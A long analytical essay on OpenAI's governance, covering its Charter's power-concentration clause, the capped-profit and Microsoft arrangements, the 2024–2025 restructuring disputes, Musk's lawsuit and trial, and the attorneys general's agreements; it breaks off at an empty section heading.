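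Altman talked about investors' gains as a problem of concentration. In his best-known remark on the subject, he said that if OpenAI succeeded, "maybe we could capture the light cone of all future value in the universe". He added that this was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have". In physics, an event's future light cone is everything that light from it could ever reach, and so everything it could ever affect. Altman meant that the owner of AGI might end up with all the wealth that humanity would ever create. Hedley and colleagues date the remark to 2020, but their footnote cites an interview posted on YouTube in May 2019, two months after OpenAI LP began.

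At that time, Altman, OpenAI's leader, thought that a small group could hold too much wealth simply by owning shares, even if nobody misused the technology. This worry is broader than the one in the power clause. His remark shows that he would not have dismissed a complaint about investors' wealth as irrelevant, but he did not mention the clause, and the remark does not show that he read it broadly.

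He objected to investors capturing the future's value, though, not to OpenAI capturing it. Under the cap, the excess in the table's last column went to a single charity with eight directors. A charity must use its money for its purpose, which greatly restricts what it may do with a fortune but does less to prevent a few people from controlling it. OpenAI called the cap "an important first step" toward ensuring that most of the value it created benefited everyone, but did not say what the next step would be.

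Altman had a second reason for the cap, which concerned OpenAI's conduct more than the distribution of wealth. In 2021 he told the journalist Ezra Klein that he and his colleagues had been very nervous about "the incentive for unlimited profit, where more is always better", especially with powerful general-purpose AI. A company has less reason to take risks for profit that its investors cannot receive. This argument is more closely related to the power clause than the light-cone remark is, because a company under less pressure for profit can more easily turn away a customer. But the pressure would ease only as investors approached the cap, because until then an extra dollar of profit was worth as much to them as it would have been in any other company.

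### Microsoft and the exclusion of AGI

In 2019 Microsoft pledged $1 billion and became OpenAI's main partner. Its licenses to OpenAI's technology would end once OpenAI built AGI. The nonprofit's board would decide when that had happened. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026), a report from the trial, confirms that Microsoft's initial agreements gave it no interest in technology developed after AGI.

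This exclusion was the part of the structure that dealt most directly with access. However much Microsoft invested, it could not buy the system that OpenAI thought would matter most. The exclusion also gave the board unusual leverage, since it could cut off OpenAI's largest backer by declaring that AGI had arrived. But that declaration would have been very hard to issue, because OpenAI depended on Microsoft for money and computing power. The Charter's definition of AGI, with its "most economically valuable work", also leaves plenty of room to say that AGI has not yet arrived.

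The exclusion covered only AGI, while the power clause applies to "AI or AGI". Microsoft could therefore use everything short of AGI, including GPT-4. In 2023 Altman told the Senate that OpenAI distributed the weights of its most powerful models only to Microsoft. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever has them can run it without the developer. Other customers sent their requests to OpenAI's servers, where the company could watch for misuse and cut them off. Whether Microsoft's privileged position amounted to undue concentration is debatable, because Microsoft also sold access to others. But if valuable AI arrived gradually, a rule that took effect only at AGI would have come too late to prevent such concentration.

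The exclusion kept AGI with the nonprofit but did not decide who would get it in the end. Hedley and colleagues say the nonprofit could have offered subsidized access or even handed control to a government body, but OpenAI had not committed to either. The founders had faced the same difficulty in 2015 with their short-lived plan for a five-person panel.

Microsoft also gained some influence over the company. Piedmont Exedra reported that Microsoft obtained the right to place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI, and in future one for every ten people OpenAI employed. Microsoft could also take part in "major decisions" that affected its commercialization of the technology. These rights fall well short of control, but a limited partner would not normally have them.

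The exclusion lasted until the October 2025 restructuring, when OpenAI also removed the profit caps. Microsoft now has access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, including AGI models verified by an independent panel, as Fortune (2025) reported.

### Objections inside OpenAI in 2019

Some people at OpenAI objected to the new arrangements before the public knew much about them. Holden Karnofsky, one of the nonprofit's outside directors, thought the conversion severely undervalued the nonprofit. OpenAI's work had belonged to the nonprofit until then, so the terms determined how much of that work's future value the nonprofit was giving away. "I can't do that in good faith," he said, according to the New Yorker passages in thezvi. Notes from the time record that he voted against the plan and that a lawyer for the board warned that his dissent might be "a flag to investigate further". The minutes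 then listed him as abstaining, apparently without his consent. OpenAI answered that several employees remember him abstaining, and it produced the minutes. The minutes can't settle the dispute because their accuracy is contested, but neither account has him voting in favor.

The other dispute was over a provision giving Microsoft the power to block a merger. Amodei discovered it in June 2019, when the deal was about to close and Altman had already agreed to preserve the stop-and-assist clause. By Amodei's account, he confronted Altman, who denied that the provision existed. Amodei then read it aloud and made another colleague confirm to Altman that it was there. Altman told the New Yorker that he did not remember the confrontation, but his answer did not explain the provision.

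In *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of the book *Empire of AI*, Hao (2025) describes how the Microsoft deal affected Amodei and the colleagues who later founded Anthropic with him. Amodei had come to see Altman's "lack of transparency on the Microsoft deal" as immoral behavior that could endanger humanity, though others might have seen it as ordinary for a Silicon Valley executive. Hao also attributes the split to a deeper disagreement about how seriously to take the risk of catastrophe, so Microsoft's terms were one cause of the departures in 2020, and perhaps not the main one. In Amodei's own account, the claim about the veto is easier to accept than the details of the argument, because it can be checked against the contract, and he says that a colleague did so.

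On a literal reading, Microsoft's veto did not stop OpenAI from keeping the promise in the stop-and-assist clause, because OpenAI could have assisted the other project without a merger, for example by lending it staff and computing power. But OpenAI had encouraged a different reading in its March announcement, which said that, as described in the Charter, it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organization even if investors received nothing. Three months later it was about to let an investor forbid such a merger. If the agreements that put the Charter first also bound Microsoft, OpenAI might have argued that they overrode the veto, but it would have been strange to leave that question for a court to decide in the last months of a race to AGI.

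Neither quarrel involved the power clause. Karnofsky was concerned about the price the nonprofit received, and Amodei about safety in a race. But the veto was relevant to concentrated power in the ordinary sense, because it let a very large company stop OpenAI from joining forces with a rival in the situation where the founders most feared what a single winner might do. Amodei had good reason to rely on another part of the Charter, since a veto over a merger is not a use of AI.

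OpenAI's announcement did not mention the veto, so outsiders who knew only the published terms could take a kinder view. Irpan (2020), in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, reasoned that people who believed AGI might come soon would need to raise a lot of money to keep any influence over it, and that the cap and the nonprofit board were attempts to reduce the risk of losing the original mission in the process. This is close to OpenAI's own explanation.

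### The safeguards Altman described to the Senate

Altman gave the fullest official account of the structure when he appeared before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee on 16 May 2023. ChatGPT was six months old, and Microsoft had announced a new multibillion-dollar investment that January. In his written statement, Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, said that OpenAI's unusual structure "ensures that it remains focused on this long-term mission". He listed five provisions:

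1. The principal entity was the nonprofit, a public charity.
2. The nonprofit fully controlled the for-profit business, which was subject to profit caps.
3. Each director had a fiduciary duty to the mission, and the principal beneficiary was humanity, "not OpenAI investors".
4. A majority of the board was independent, and independent directors held no equity.
5. "Binding legal commitments" capped the profits of investors and employees, and the nonprofit kept all the remaining value.

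He then reassured the senators about Microsoft, writing that it had no board seat and did not control OpenAI, and that "AGI technologies are explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". These statements fit the published terms, but the passage left out Microsoft's right to take part in major decisions and its power, according to Amodei, to block mergers. He also summarized the Charter in one sentence that follows its four headings and does not mention concentrated power, so the senators were not told that OpenAI had promised to avoid enabling uses that gave anyone too much power.

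Six months later, the board's failed attempt to dismiss Altman showed that full legal control did not guarantee control in practice. The caps on investors' returns proved easier to remove than "binding" suggests. Investors could not demand more than the contract allowed, but the parties to a contract can usually agree to change it. The main obstacle was the nonprofit directors' duty to accept a change only if it served the mission.

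The legal scholars who have since examined these safeguards mostly thought them strong on paper. Lucian Bebchuk and Lawrence Lessig of Harvard and Michael Dorff of UCLA were among the signatories of *Not for Private Gain*, and Dorff also signed the May 2025 follow-up. The follow-up explains how two of the safeguards worked together. The operating agreement gave the company the same duty as the nonprofit, to put the mission and Charter first. Without that agreement, the company's managers might have owed more to investors. Full management control gave the nonprofit's board the means to carry out the duty, which it would otherwise have lacked.

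The scholars were defending the safeguards against a plan to remove them, so they had a reason to stress the safeguards' value. Even so, they conceded that the safeguards "were apparently not enough to prevent management from pushing to remove them". They also listed cases in which OpenAI had reportedly cut safety testing short or broken promises, and acknowledged that a reader might take the list as proof that the structure did not work. They replied that a legally binding commitment gives the authorities something to enforce, and that they could enforce it if OpenAI violated it. This argument is legally persuasive, but it relies on a public official being willing to sue one of the most valuable companies in the country.

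They also asked the attorneys general to make sure that the board had its own staff and budget, regular updates on anything at OpenAI that might conflict with the mission, and prompt answers to its questions. McCauley's experience suggests that the updates and prompt answers would have been useful years earlier. Outsiders can't easily judge how much power the board had, because the details were in the operating agreement, and OpenAI had still not made its full text public by May 2025.

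## The 2024 plan to end nonprofit control and the objections of former employees

On 27 December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to replace this structure. *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission* (OpenAI, 2024) proposed turning the capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary shares and OpenAI's mission as its stated public benefit. The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would receive shares in the PBC, at a value set by independent financial advisers, and would hire staff for charitable work "in sectors such as health care, education, and science".

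Under the plan, the nonprofit would have owned part of OpenAI but no longer controlled it. Campaigners at Not for Private Gain later described the plan as "a typical PBC" alongside an entirely separate philanthropic nonprofit with no explicit connection to AI safety. OpenAI said the nonprofit would become stronger because its shares would make it "one of the best resourced non-profits in history".

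### OpenAI's case for the change

OpenAI planned to end nonprofit control mainly because it needed to raise more money. In 2019 it had estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion. By the end of 2024 large companies were investing hundreds of billions in AI, and OpenAI wrote that it needed "more capital than we'd imagined". Investors were willing to provide it, but at that scale they wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness", meaning ordinary shares like those of other companies. According to a court filing quoted in *Not for Private Gain*, the open letter of April 2025, investors in recent rounds could withdraw from certain funding commitments, or get their money back with interest, if OpenAI failed to simplify its capital structure.

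OpenAI also wrote that its existing structure did not let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission", a feature it had treated as an advantage in 2019. It added that the structure made it hard for the nonprofit to do more than control the business.

The announcement does not mention the Charter, although its only footnote repeats the Charter's definition of AGI almost word for word. OpenAI came closest to discussing concentrated power when it welcomed the "vibrant competition" from commercial rivals and open-source models, for which it took some credit. Competition does make it less likely that one company will end up with all the power. But OpenAI then cited its competitors' spending as a reason to raise more money itself, and did not discuss what should happen if it pulled far ahead of them.

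The plan would have kept the wording of the power clause but removed most of its legal support. The capped-profit company's operating agreement put the Charter's principles ahead of profit. The directors of a public benefit corporation weigh its mission against shareholders' interests, so they would have had to judge whether to make a lucrative sale that threatened to concentrate power.

Fortune (2024) expected the limits on investors' returns to change too, along with the rule that denied them rights to AGI. It also highlighted OpenAI's remark that it had come to see its mission as "a continuous objective" rather than building one particular system. The AGI rule depended on the board being able to declare that AGI had arrived, and that moment is much harder to identify if AGI is not a single system.

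Former employees objected at once. Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's work on AI policy, saw "red flags" in the proposal, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). He asked how OpenAI would divide the voting rights, and worried that a well-funded nonprofit alongside the PBC would give the company too much freedom to become a "normal company". He thought the original mission had to apply to ordinary product decisions such as pricing and safety measures. His objection is a good one because those decisions determine who can use OpenAI's systems and for what, and a foundation that makes grants to schools and hospitals has no say in them.

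### Musk's lawsuit and Encode's brief

Musk was already trying to stop the change in court. He had sued in a California state court early in 2024, claiming that OpenAI had broken a "Founding Agreement" by privatizing GPT-4, which he described as the world's first AGI. OpenAI called the suit "frivolous" and "incoherent", Fortune (2024) reported. Musk dropped it and filed a broader one in federal court that August. By December his co-plaintiffs were xAI and Shivon Zilis, who had been the go-between in 2017, and the defendants included Microsoft and Reid Hoffman. He had also asked for a preliminary injunction, an order blocking the restructuring until the trial.

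On the day OpenAI published its plan, Encode, a youth-led advocacy group, asked the court for permission to support that part of Musk's case as an amicus curiae, or "friend of the court", an outsider who offers a judge information or arguments. Its *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024) included the proposed brief. Musk's side consented to the filing, but OpenAI, Microsoft and Hoffman did not.

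Encode could appeal to the public interest because a judge considering an injunction must take it into account when the effects will reach beyond the parties. It argued that the public would lose a legal protection because OpenAI's "fiduciary duty to humanity would evaporate". The nonprofit's directors had a duty to advance its charitable purpose, but under Delaware law the directors of a PBC owe no duty to the people who are supposed to benefit.

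It then quoted the stop-and-assist clause in full and asked how a company that had to seek a return for investors could legally stop competing with another company and start helping it. Encode probably overstated the legal obstacle, since Delaware law gives the directors of a PBC wide discretion in balancing competing interests, and they might be able to defend such a decision. Its argument is stronger on enforcement, because nobody acting for the public could make the directors stop if they chose to keep competing.

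Encode found another safeguard in a text message that Altman had sent in October 2022 and OpenAI had recently published. Altman wrote that the capped-profit structure "also lets the board cancel all equity if needed for safety". A board with that power could wipe out every investor's claim on the company, a far more drastic check on private wealth than capping returns at 100 times the investment. Encode said the board would lose this power in the restructuring. It also argued that control over AGI was itself a charitable asset that the nonprofit should not sell at any price, citing OpenAI's own warning to investors that money might not matter much in a world with AGI.

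Encode quoted the Charter's sentence about fiduciary duty, part of its mission statement, and its stop-and-assist clause, but not the power clause. It did raise related concerns, listing "democratic erosion" among the present harms of AI and contrasting a public charity with an organization working for "a few privileged investors". It also cited OpenAI's 2017 registration with California, in which OpenAI said it wanted AI's benefits to be "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". That standard is more demanding than avoiding undue concentration, and it would have suited Encode's purpose better than the power clause.

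OpenAI's announcement the same day served as its answer. OpenAI and Encode agreed that the new board would weigh investors' interests against the mission. OpenAI thought this would help the mission by letting the company raise the money it needed, while Encode thought the board would favor investors whenever the two conflicted. OpenAI did not explain how a public benefit corporation would keep the stop-and-assist promise.

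Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted Encode's brief, but in March 2025 she refused to halt the restructuring, as NBC San Diego reported. The case continued toward a trial.

### The former employees' brief and Markov's declaration

On 11 April 2025, twelve people who had worked at OpenAI between 2018 and 2024 asked to file a brief opposing requests by OpenAI and Microsoft to dismiss Musk's suit. Lawrence Lessig of Harvard Law School submitted it for them. MLex's *Former OpenAI employees say Microsoft, OpenAI should face Musk's US lawsuit* (2025) summarized their view that ending the nonprofit's controlling role would contradict the company's "charter commitments" and breach the trust of employees and donors who had relied on them.

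Some of the twelve former employees had turned down offers from Google or Anthropic because they believed nonprofit oversight would keep OpenAI ethical, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*. They said OpenAI had used the structure as a recruiting tool, particularly with people who worried about AI safety. Their accounts are useful evidence of how OpenAI had presented the Charter, which partly influenced their career decisions.

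The Charter provision The Decoder quotes from the twelve former employees' brief is again the stop-and-assist clause. They argued that after the restructuring OpenAI could "no longer credibly commit" to it, because shareholders would have every reason to "race ahead to catch up, potentially cutting corners on safety". More broadly, they objected to the loss of nonprofit control, without which they thought the Charter could not be enforced. None of the passages quoted by The Decoder, MLex or Fortune concerns the power clause.

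One of the twelve, the researcher Todor Markov, added a three-page declaration that was harsher than the brief. He had concluded that Altman was "a person of low integrity" after a dispute over departing staff, who would lose equity they had already earned unless they signed lifetime agreements not to criticize the company. Altman at first denied knowing about the agreements, but documents with his signature later emerged. Markov decided that Altman was probably misleading employees about other things too, including the Charter. He wrote that the Charter had been "a smoke screen" for recruiting and keeping idealistic people and had put "no real check" on the company's growth or its efforts to build AGI. Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*, says the Charter contains a pledge about concentrating power, but that description is hers, not Markov's.

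Markov's specific evidence about the agreements supports his low opinion of Altman's honesty about them. His conclusion about the Charter goes further, because it infers a general deception from one case. In the reported passages, he gives no example of OpenAI doing something the Charter should have prevented. By then he worked at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, which is some reason for caution. But he also told Goldman that much of his savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won. He said on X that his position had "nothing to do with Elon Musk".

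Markov's declaration is in some tension with the brief it accompanied. If the Charter had never been a real check, removing the nonprofit's control would have done the public little harm. The two are consistent if the nonprofit's board had the legal power to enforce the Charter but, in Markov's experience, did not use it.

OpenAI did not comment directly on what Markov said about Altman. It responded to the brief by saying that "our nonprofit isn't going anywhere, and our mission will remain the same", and added that Anthropic, where some of the twelve now worked, was also a PBC. The first remark did not address the complaint that the nonprofit would lose control. The comparison with Anthropic was fairer, though Anthropic had never been a charity and had no charitable assets to protect. Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff welcomed the brief. ArcaMax reported him as saying that Altman had "presented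 OpenAI’s charitable mission as binding" to exploit Musk and talented researchers.

### Why the judge refused the brief

Gonzalez Rogers rejected the former employees' brief when she ruled on the motions to dismiss, because it "contains factual assertions" and did not help her with the legal issues in those motions. At that stage of an American lawsuit, the judge generally assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether the law would give a remedy if they were. Outsiders' testimony about what OpenAI told its recruits is not relevant to that question, even if it is accurate. Encode had written about the public interest at a time when the judge was obliged to consider it, whereas the twelve former employees offered evidence before there was a trial to hear it. Her refusal was therefore not a judgment on whether the Charter was binding or whether OpenAI had kept to it.

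The Charter's date would have made it awkward evidence for Musk in any case. His claims depended on what the founders had promised him in return for his money, beginning in 2015. OpenAI published the Charter in April 2018, after he had left the board, so it cannot have persuaded him to make his early donations. He could still have used it to show how OpenAI's leaders understood their earlier promises, since OpenAI said at the time that it had been refining the strategy for two years. But that argument was risky because Altman had sent Musk the draft, which predicted that OpenAI would need substantial resources, and Musk had replied "Sounds fine".

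The former employees had worked at OpenAI when the Charter was its public statement of principles, and some of them said they had relied on it. They could say the most about the Charter, but they were not the ones suing, and the person who was suing could make little use of it.

### The open letter to the attorneys general

Less than two weeks later, many of the same critics addressed *Not for Private Gain* to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could sue on the public's behalf. Fortune reported that the group also sent it to the nonprofit's board. Its signatories included the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton, Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, along with ten former OpenAI employees, five of whom had joined the April brief. Lessig, two people from Encode, and Tyler Whitmer, who had been Encode's lawyer, also signed. Because the groups behind the three documents overlap, their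 agreement on what was wrong with the plan counts for less than it would if they had reached it separately.

The signatories summarized their case in a table of six safeguards.

| Safeguard | Existing structure | December 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Profit is subordinate to the charitable purpose | Yes | No |
| Leaders have a duty to the charitable purpose, which attorneys general can enforce | Yes | No |
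| Investors' profits are capped, and the excess goes to the nonprofit | Yes | "Rumored no" |
| A majority of the board is independent | Yes | Unknown |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | Yes | "No by default" |
| OpenAI keeps the stop-and-assist commitment | Yes | Unknown |

Only the last safeguard is a promise in the Charter. Elsewhere in the letter, the signatories quote the Charter's mission statement, its sentences about fiduciary duty and conflicts of interest, and the stop-and-assist clause, but not the power clause. They also ask whether the PBC would recommit to "the principles in the Charter", which would include the power clause, but their example is again stop-and-assist.

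Yet much of what worried them was concentrated power. They warned that lifting the caps might cause "a massive reallocation of wealth from humanity at large" to shareholders, and that AGI itself would presumably belong to the PBC and its investors. Both complaints concern ownership, which the power clause covers only if ownership counts as a use of AI. The stop-and-assist clause was much easier to argue from because it describes a particular situation in which OpenAI must act against its shareholders' interests, which shareholders would clearly resist. This is probably why the critics kept returning to it, though none of them explained the choice.

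The signatories argued that no price could compensate the nonprofit for losing control. They asked readers to imagine a charity for the safe development of nuclear technology that sold its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pursue other good causes. The comparison works only if AGI is both near and as important as OpenAI has said, which OpenAI could hardly dispute. They also noted that OpenAI was offering the nonprofit shares in exchange for its existing economic interest, but nothing for the control it would give up.

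In a court filing that the signatories quoted, OpenAI argued for the restructuring by saying that all its significant competitors could offer conventional equity to investors and employees, while its own profit interests were less familiar. The signatories replied that this explained why OpenAI might want to remove the profit caps, but not why the nonprofit had to lose control. They added that the board could already consider investors' interests when that helped the mission. They also suggested that if the fear was that a Chinese company would reach AGI first, OpenAI could lend its computing power and staff to another American company.

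In May 2025 OpenAI revised its plan so that the nonprofit would stay in control, as the signatories had mainly wanted. It then raised money with ordinary shares and no profit caps, so investors evidently could accept nonprofit control once they had conventional equity. The signatories had also asked the attorneys general to preserve the caps, but did not get this.

### The Charter at the trial

Musk's case went to trial in Oakland, California, at the end of April 2026. By then OpenAI had completed its restructuring, and he wanted the court to undo it, remove Altman and Brockman, and award the nonprofit up to $134 billion. In *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies*, he had promised not to seek any remedy that would benefit him personally and had asked that all "ill-gotten gains", including Microsoft's, go to the nonprofit.

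Musk's lawyers based the case on OpenAI's promises from 2015. Steven Molo began his opening argument by quoting OpenAI's founding mission statement about benefiting humanity without the need to make anyone rich (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In his closing argument, Molo said OpenAI had failed to open-source its technology or put safety first, "as required by OpenAI’s founding charter", in the words of Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026). Bloomberg did not specify which document he meant, but it was more likely the certificate of incorporation. In the 2015 version, OpenAI said it would seek to open-source technology when applicable. OpenAI made no such promise in the 2018 Charter and warned there that it would publish less.

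Rosie Campbell, one of the twelve former employees (Goldman lists her as Rosemary Campbell), gave the testimony most relevant to the power clause. In 2024 she belonged to OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that the team was particularly concerned about "concentrations of power", in which a few companies control a disproportionate share of AI capability. At the end of 2024 OpenAI told her it was dissolving the team. She left, and testified that OpenAI would struggle to fulfill its mission "without that kind of work being done".

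Campbell's testimony shows that OpenAI employed people to think about concentrated power six years after it published the Charter, and that it disbanded their team at about the time it proposed to end nonprofit control. She did not say that one decision led to the other. Her team's definition concerned who possesses AI, as the founders' had in 2015, so it covered OpenAI itself, which the power clause may not do. The report of her testimony does not mention her citing the clause.

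Under cross-examination, she also disputed OpenAI's main reason for the restructuring. OpenAI's lawyer asked whether she understood that developing AI took enormous computing power, such as Microsoft supplied. She agreed that commercial products needed it, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Her answer is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's argument in the Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI to influence how AGI turned out. It makes sense only if one thinks the mission can succeed without OpenAI in the lead. The Charter also allows for this, since it counts helping others to build beneficial AGI as success.

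The other witnesses who criticized OpenAI's governance talked about Altman's honesty and the nonprofit's money. Tasha McCauley, the former director, said in a recorded deposition that she had once been "cautiously optimistic" about a structure built to resist investors, but that the board came to have "real doubts" about whether it could trust what Altman told it. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School hired by Musk's side as an expert, said the nonprofit had given up significant value in its 2023 deal with Microsoft and again in the 2025 restructuring without properly assessing what it got in return. His opinion assumed that Musk's lawyers would prove the facts they had given him. OpenAI's lawyer asked whether there was any part of the mission that the nonprofit, with a stake worth about $200 billion, could not afford. Schizer answered that it could have had more money with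 a more responsible board.

Musk's lawyers also questioned Brockman about his fortune. They produced a 2017 journal entry in which he had asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He testified that his stake in OpenAI was now worth nearly $30 billion, according to Wang. The exchange was more relevant to the Charter than the lawyers seem to have argued, because the paragraph after the power clause promises to minimize conflicts of interest among OpenAI's employees. The size of Brockman's stake is a better test of that promise than of any promise about the uses of AI.

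OpenAI had some evidence that the nonprofit still exercised control. Zico Kolter, who chairs its Safety and Security Committee, testified that the committee had twice formally asked the company to delay a model and had met no resistance. Not for Private Gain (2026) called this encouraging, but complained that nobody outside OpenAI knew when or why the committee had made the requests.

The jury heard a good deal about Musk's alleged desire for concentrated power. OpenAI's April 2025 countersuit had alleged that he was using bad-faith tactics to gain control of AI technology for his own benefit. At the trial, OpenAI's lawyers used his old messages to portray him as power-hungry, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). This helped OpenAI with the jury, but it did not address the objections of the former employees, who did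 not want Musk in charge either.

The judge also warned the lawyers not to get "sidetracked" by AI's dangers, Wang reported. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reported that each side still accused the other of caring too little about safety. The judge's warning was sensible in a case about a donor's money, but it left little room to argue about what the Charter's phrase "unduly concentrate power" means.

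Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, told the jury in closing that Musk had not proved any restriction on his donations or any commitment to keep the business a nonprofit. She also reminded jurors that he had joined the founders' discussions of a for-profit company. Molo responded to the argument about the nonprofit's wealth that a man who steals a million dollars from a bank cannot defend himself by saying he left a hundred million behind.

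### The verdict and Musk's appeal

On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide, unanimously, that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory and did not bind the judge, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it immediately, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it (Michigan Public, 2026). She dismissed the claims against Microsoft on the same ground.

Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust. OpenAI created the capped-profit company in 2019 and he did not sue until 2024, so he needed to show that the alleged breach, or his discovery of it, came later. According to the Daily Journal, the judge twice refused to end the case on this ground before trial because Musk's account of events would have made his suit timely. He relied heavily on Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023, but the jurors did not accept his account.

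The verdict form, reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026), shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing, but both sides described the verdict as something else. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt said the jurors had found that Musk's stories were "stories, not facts", and that OpenAI was a "mission-driven organization". Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and wrote that nobody who had followed the case could doubt that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity. "The only question is WHEN they did it!" he wrote, but the jury had decided the question of timing against him. The time limit was also more than a technicality, because investors and employees had spent years making decisions based on a structure that Musk had known about.

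Musk announced on the day of the verdict that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Fortune reported that Gonzalez Rogers had already suggested an appeal would be difficult. Appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact, and the date by which someone should have known of an injury is largely a question of fact. If Musk won the appeal, the case would usually return to the trial court, where it would still depend mainly on what the founders had promised him before the Charter existed.

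## What the attorneys general of California and Delaware required in 2025

Musk's suit failed because he brought it too late, and the former employees had no claim of their own. Neither problem applied to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who had both been examining OpenAI's plans since before the company announced them. In Delaware, Kathy Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024, after news reports that OpenAI meant to restructure. Her office hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said in October 2025 that his office had been investigating for a year and a half.

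Neither attorney general named concentrated power as a concern. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, Attorney General Jennings wanted the "public safety mission" to take priority over the business's financial interests, the nonprofit to stay in control, and the nonprofit to be treated fairly in money and in access to technology. California Attorney General Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that he had secured the proper use of charitable assets, priority for safety, and a commitment that OpenAI would stay in California.

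### From the revised plan to the agreements

On 5 May 2025, after pressure from the offices of both attorneys general, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control. It still planned to turn the business into a public benefit corporation (PBC), and it confirmed that it would remove the limits on investors' profits.

A week later, the critics at Not for Private Gain (2025) replied in a follow-up letter that voting control would achieve little if the PBC's directors had the wrong legal duties. By default, directors appointed by the nonprofit would have to weigh shareholders' interests just as investors' appointees would. The nonprofit could dismiss a director who put profit first, but a replacement facing the same facts under the same law might have to make the same choice. The group therefore asked the attorneys general to have the PBC's certificate of incorporation state that its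 directors and officers owed their primary duty to "OpenAI’s charitable mission and Charter". It also wanted the nonprofit to have the power to fire executives as well as directors, or some other independent means of enforcement.

OpenAI's lawyers wrote to Bonta on 15 May in response to a separate petition from California nonprofits. They promised that the nonprofit could remove PBC directors "at any time, for any reason", and that changes to the mission and any sale of the company would need the nonprofit's consent. But they confirmed the critics' main point, that the directors would have to balance the mission against the interests of shareholders and of people the company materially affects. They quoted the Charter's definition of AGI, its mission statement and its argument for staying at the cutting edge, but not the power clause.

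Investors did not seem alarmed by the revised plan. SoftBank, which could withdraw $10 billion of its investment if the restructuring stalled, said that "nothing has really changed", according to *What OpenAI told California's attorney general*, an article in Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism. The article takes this as a sign that nonprofit control would be mostly nominal. That may be right, but SoftBank could also have been content because it was getting ordinary shares without a profit cap, regardless of who appointed the board.

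After further negotiations, OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with California on 27 October, and Delaware issued its Statement of No Objection the next day, when the recapitalization took effect. The main change since May was that the PBC's directors would have to put the mission first, but only on "safety and security issues".

### What OpenAI promised about the Charter

OpenAI made a promise about the Charter to each state. In its memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), it agreed that the PBC "will publish" the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". According to Delaware's announcement, by contrast, the commitment to keep the same mission includes "the PBC using the principles" in the Charter to carry it out.

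Read strictly, the memorandum's sentence about the Charter contains only a promise to keep the Charter on a website. The rest of the sentence describes the Charter, and a description is not usually an undertaking. But the memorandum presents the sentence as one of OpenAI's representations, and Bonta expressly relied on the accuracy of those representations. If the PBC published the Charter but ignored it, California could argue that OpenAI had misled the state about which principles it would use.

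Delaware's wording is better for anyone relying on the power clause, because it requires the PBC to use the principles. However, that wording comes from a press release, and the operative document is the Statement of No Objection. Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (November 2025), the campaigners' assessment of the outcome, uses one quotation about "the principles the PBC will use" for both agreements, so their wording is probably similar.

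In November 2025 the campaigners wrote that the attorneys general had required the PBC to "adopt" the Charter, but in the checklist of Not for Private Gain (2026), the commitment is that the PBC "publishes" it. The group marked OpenAI compliant because the text was still online. Anyone can check that, but it does not show whether the company follows the Charter.

The power clause is among the principles under either wording, but OpenAI may be free to change it. The memorandum refers to the Charter "as published at" a web address, which could mean the text of October 2025 or whatever the page contains later. The nonprofit must approve in writing any change to the PBC's mission or governance guidelines. California must have 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to certain other steps, such as moving either headquarters out of the state. Amending the Charter is not listed among the changes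 that need written approval or the steps that need notice.

The best evidence that officials cared about the Charter is a remark by a lawyer in Jennings's office, who said "The charter was important to us" and called it "one of the key concessions that we got". Not for Private Gain quotes the remark from a Financial Times article of 30 October 2025 by George Hammond, Cristina Criddle and Stephen Morris. The group takes it to be about the OpenAI Charter and is probably right, since it had read the article. Still, the lawyer could have meant the PBC's certificate, which contained another important concession, the rule on safety and security. Even on the group's reading, the remark was about the Charter as a whole, and the group used it to support the stop-and-assist clause.

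Not for Private Gain also pointed out that the concession does not legally bind the PBC to the stop-and-assist commitment, because the commitment is not in the PBC's certificate. The same is true of the power clause. The critics had asked in May for a certificate that put both the mission and the Charter first, but the certificate puts only the mission first, and only for one class of decisions.

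The Charter's principles, including the power clause, no longer took precedence over profit, as they had under the capped-profit company's operating agreement. In exchange, the attorneys general gained a written promise about the Charter that they could cite in court, which made the power clause somewhat easier for a public official to invoke. Before, they would have had to argue from the nonprofit directors' general duties.

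### How far the agreements bind OpenAI

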